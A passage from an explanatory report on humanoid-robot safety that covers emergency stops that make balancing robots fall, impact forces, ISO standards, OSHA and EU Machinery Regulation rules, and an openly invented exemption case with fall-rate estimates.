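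Ding and colleagues tested a G1 in a small work area. They broke its connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that the method works, but twelve trials, like the twelve scenes in Nuro's simulation, are too few to show how reliable it is.

### What a fall could do to a person

No regulator appears to publish a count of people hurt by falling humanoids, so the evidence comes from forces and pressures. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published limits for robots that touch people, which allow about 140 newtons on the chest for a sustained squeeze and twice that for a brief impact. In simulation, a fall in damping mode produces about eleven times the brief-impact limit, and the protective fall produces more than four times that limit. The comparison is rough,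 because the simulated robot hits the floor, which is harder than a person, and the limits are meant to prevent pain as well as injury. But a person caught between the robot and the floor could not move away from the impact.

The protective fall was also designed to limit damage to the robot. In training, Meng and colleagues penalized impacts on its head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as impacts on its shins and shoulders, because the head and hands are expensive to replace. The training did not model bystanders. The robot learned to twist its upper body and throw out its arms, which could make the fall more dangerous for someone standing next to it.

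Padding helps both the robot and whatever it hits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid in a material that stiffens on impact. The robot survived more than 30 hard falls with the padding but broke after one or two without it. When the robot's arm hit a punching bag, the padding reduced the peak pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals, still above ISO's limit of about 2.5 megapascals for a brief blow to the breastbone. The area above 2.5 megapascals shrank from 3.7 to 1.0 square centimeters.

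### Fences, fixed places and known tasks

Other parts of robot safety besides the emergency stop also assume a machine unlike a walking robot. Industrial robot rules developed around arms that stay in one place, and they protected people mainly by keeping them away. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, traces the need for such rules to January 25, 1979, when a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had gone in to get parts himself.

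The danger zone around a humanoid robot moves with it. A fence can enclose the whole area where the robot walks, but companies want humanoids partly because they could work in spaces built for people. Koetsier (2026) reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that the robots were starting to leave their cages.

Ding and colleagues show how much room a slow stop takes. They put a light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a row of beams, on the open side of their robot's work area. The standard for placing such devices uses the formula S = KT + C, where S is the distance from the curtain to the danger, K is a person's assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T is the total time to stop, and C is a small allowance for reaching through the beams. The researchers put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it for the robot to come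 to rest. Leaving out C, the distance is

1.6 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 meters

The work area measures 3 by 1.5 meters, so the safety distance takes up most or all of it, depending on which side is open. With the shortest measured stop, 0.3 seconds, the distance would be about 0.7 meters. A robot walking toward the curtain needs even more room.

The standards also assume a set task. Whoever installs an industrial robot normally assesses the risks of a particular tool, load and path. Humanoids are sold as able to do many jobs, and each job changes the risk. The robot in the Siemens test moved a one-inch cube. If it carried a 10 kg box, it would balance differently and could drop the box on someone as well as fall on them.

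Factories can also train the people who work near robots and keep everyone else out. In a hospital or a home, a child may walk up to the robot, and the people nearby may not know where the stop button is.

### Which standards apply now

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks of a robot that moves around | Revised in 2025 |
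| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | The same, as a US national standard | The same | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance | In force |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Homes and other non-industrial places | Draft |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including household ones | Industrial workplaces | 2014 edition, under revision |

The 2025 version of ISO 10218 is stricter and more detailed about how reliable a robot's safety functions must be. It also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document on robots that work beside people, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes. Those changes help with robot arms that share a bench with workers, but they don't cover how to stop a walking robot in the middle of a step.

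The United States also has a standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08. Its first part, which covers the robot itself, dates from 2020, and the industry reaffirmed it in 2026. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a new third part covers the duties of companies that use the robots.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO explained in its proposal that none of its published standards covered industrial robots that balance, although some facilities were already using them. The draft applies to any robot that "could become unstable in the absence of power", a possibility the emergency-stop rule overlooks. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on it, and ISO appears not to have published a final version since. A second part, on installing the robots for particular uses, will follow.

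Even the finished standard will leave out many humanoids. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a person steers from another room, even though that robot also needs power to balance.

Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, described another new standard, the first international test standard for walking robots. It measures how well a robot walks on stairs, slopes and obstacles, and it isn't a safety rule. A robot that does well on stairs is less likely to fall, but the result doesn't show what happens when somebody presses the stop button.

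Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology. Novanta, a supplier of robot components, argues in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that safety standards "must evolve just as quickly" as the robots. Ding and colleagues used certified parts for everything outside the robot but declined to claim that the complete system is certifiable.

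### The United States: the employer's duty

No US agency approves robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most private workplaces, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules for machinery and on employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm.

The emergency-stop categories come from voluntary industry standards, so an employer can put a humanoid that stays powered after an emergency stop into a warehouse without prior approval. If the robot then falls on a worker, OSHA can use the standard as evidence that the hazard was well known. This resembles self-certification of cars, except that the main responsibility falls on the company that uses the machine.

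One binding OSHA rule does fit humanoids badly. Before anyone repairs a machine, workers must disconnect it from its energy source and make any stored energy safe, including the energy in raised parts that could fall. Nearly all of a standing humanoid's weight is in raised parts. Workers can comply by sitting the robot down or hanging it from a frame, but they can't do that with a robot that has frozen in the middle of an aisle.

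An employer can apply for a permanent variance to depart from an OSHA standard. It must prove that its methods would make the workplace as safe and healthful as the standard would. It must also tell its workers about the application, and they can ask for a hearing. A variance can cover any number of machines, but it belongs to the employer, so a robot maker can't get one on behalf of all its customers. The employer also still has a general duty to deal with recognized hazards.

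These rules protect employees. For a robot in a private home, the government relies mostly on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall after a dangerous product has gone on sale.

### The European Union: the Machinery Regulation

The EU puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. Its Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from January 20, 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before that date may stay on sale, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy.

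European law is more flexible about emergency stops than the standards are. It requires a stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and cutting the power to a walking robot creates such a risk. Standards are optional ways of meeting the law, so a maker doesn't need an exemption from the stop categories, but it has to show by other means that its robot is safe. A harmonized European standard would make that easier, because a machine that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Work on a European version of the balancing-robot standard began in January 2026, according to the entry for *prEN ISO 25785-1* in the project list of DIN, the German standards body.

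For most machines, the maker does its own assessment and declares that the machine complies. Outside assessment is compulsory for a short list that includes safety components and built-in safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether a typical humanoid is on that list depends on how one reads "self-evolving", because developers usually train the balancing software in simulation and freeze it before sale. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that frozen models count because their unpredictability comes from the way they learned. Limiting the phrase to software that still learns after sale fits its ordinary meaning better, but including frozen models makes more sense for safety. A frozen network is just as hard to inspect, and if a robot's emergency stop depends on it, an error can make the robot fall on someone.

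A law simplifying the EU's AI rules, in force since July 27, 2026, has already amended the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. AI safety functions in machines would otherwise have had to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and apply by August 2, 2028.

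European unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) say that it followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and leaves safeguards uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognize a worker, with no record to show why.

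The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for other products to the same date, August 2, 2028, so the complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. The worry about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over. A humanoid sold in 2027 will face the general machinery requirements without detailed ones for learned software.

### Illustration: an exemption for one humanoid

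This case is invented, as are any numbers without a source. A regulator makes the emergency-stop rule binding, and a warehouse company asks to use 50 humanoids, each 1.4 meters tall, that stay powered after a stop. The company has to settle five things.

NHTSA compared Nuro's vehicle with a version of it that met every rule. Using that method for walking robots would justify almost any exemption, because the compliant version is a humanoid that collapses whenever someone presses the emergency-stop button. A better baseline is a wheeled robot that moves the same boxes and stays upright without power.

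**The equivalence argument.** Each robot works 2,000 hours a year and receives two stop commands per eight-hour shift, so the fleet receives 25,000 a year. If 5 percent of stops end in a fall, close to what Long and colleagues saw on the easier movements, and someone is within reach 10 percent of the time, the number of people hit each year is

25,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 125

The 10 percent may well be too low, since people tend to press the button when somebody is in danger. To get down to one a year, the company could keep people farther away, so that someone is within reach only 1 percent of the time, and reduce the failure rate to 0.4 percent. Showing that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 750 stops without a fall. The tests should include stops in the middle of a step.

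A humanoid that falls on one person a year is still worse than the wheeled robot, which doesn't fall on anyone. The company could argue that the humanoid prevents other injuries, for example by lifting boxes that the wheeled robot can't and that people now lift by hand. OSHA's variance test might allow that argument, because it compares the safety of workplaces. Otherwise the company has to keep everyone out of the humanoid's reach, which removes much of the reason to buy one.

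An initial limit of 50 robots would be enough. Together they would receive 100 stop commands a day, so the regulator would have 750 results in eight working days. A fleet of 2,500 cars, by contrast, needs about two years to produce useful evidence on deaths. The regulator could raise the limit to 500 robots once the first 50 had met the target. Each change to the balancing software would restart the count, but this burden is tolerable because the count takes only eight working days.

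**The reportable events.** The deadlines below are similar to those NHTSA set for Zoox in 2025.

| Event | Deadline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person | 1 business day | Possible injury |
| Any fall, even with nobody nearby | 5 business days | Early warning, including of falls that no stop command caused |
| A stop that takes longer than the safety distance assumes | 5 business days | People may be standing too close |
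| A person within reach of a walking robot | Monthly | Tests the 1 percent assumption |
| Hours walked and stops commanded | Monthly | Needed to calculate rates |
| New balancing software | Before use | Restarts the count |

To stop the fleet, a single command has to reach all 50 robots without cutting their power. Each one would finish its step, put down its load, kneel and then switch itself off. A robot that loses its connection would have to do the same on its own after a fixed time. Some situations would need a different response, since a robot on a staircase can't safely kneel. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that companies should define approved exit states in advance for robots that lose their permission to operate. The company would also need staff who can move a 42 kg robot out of a fire exit, and the robots would need joints that release so that staff can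 fold and carry them.
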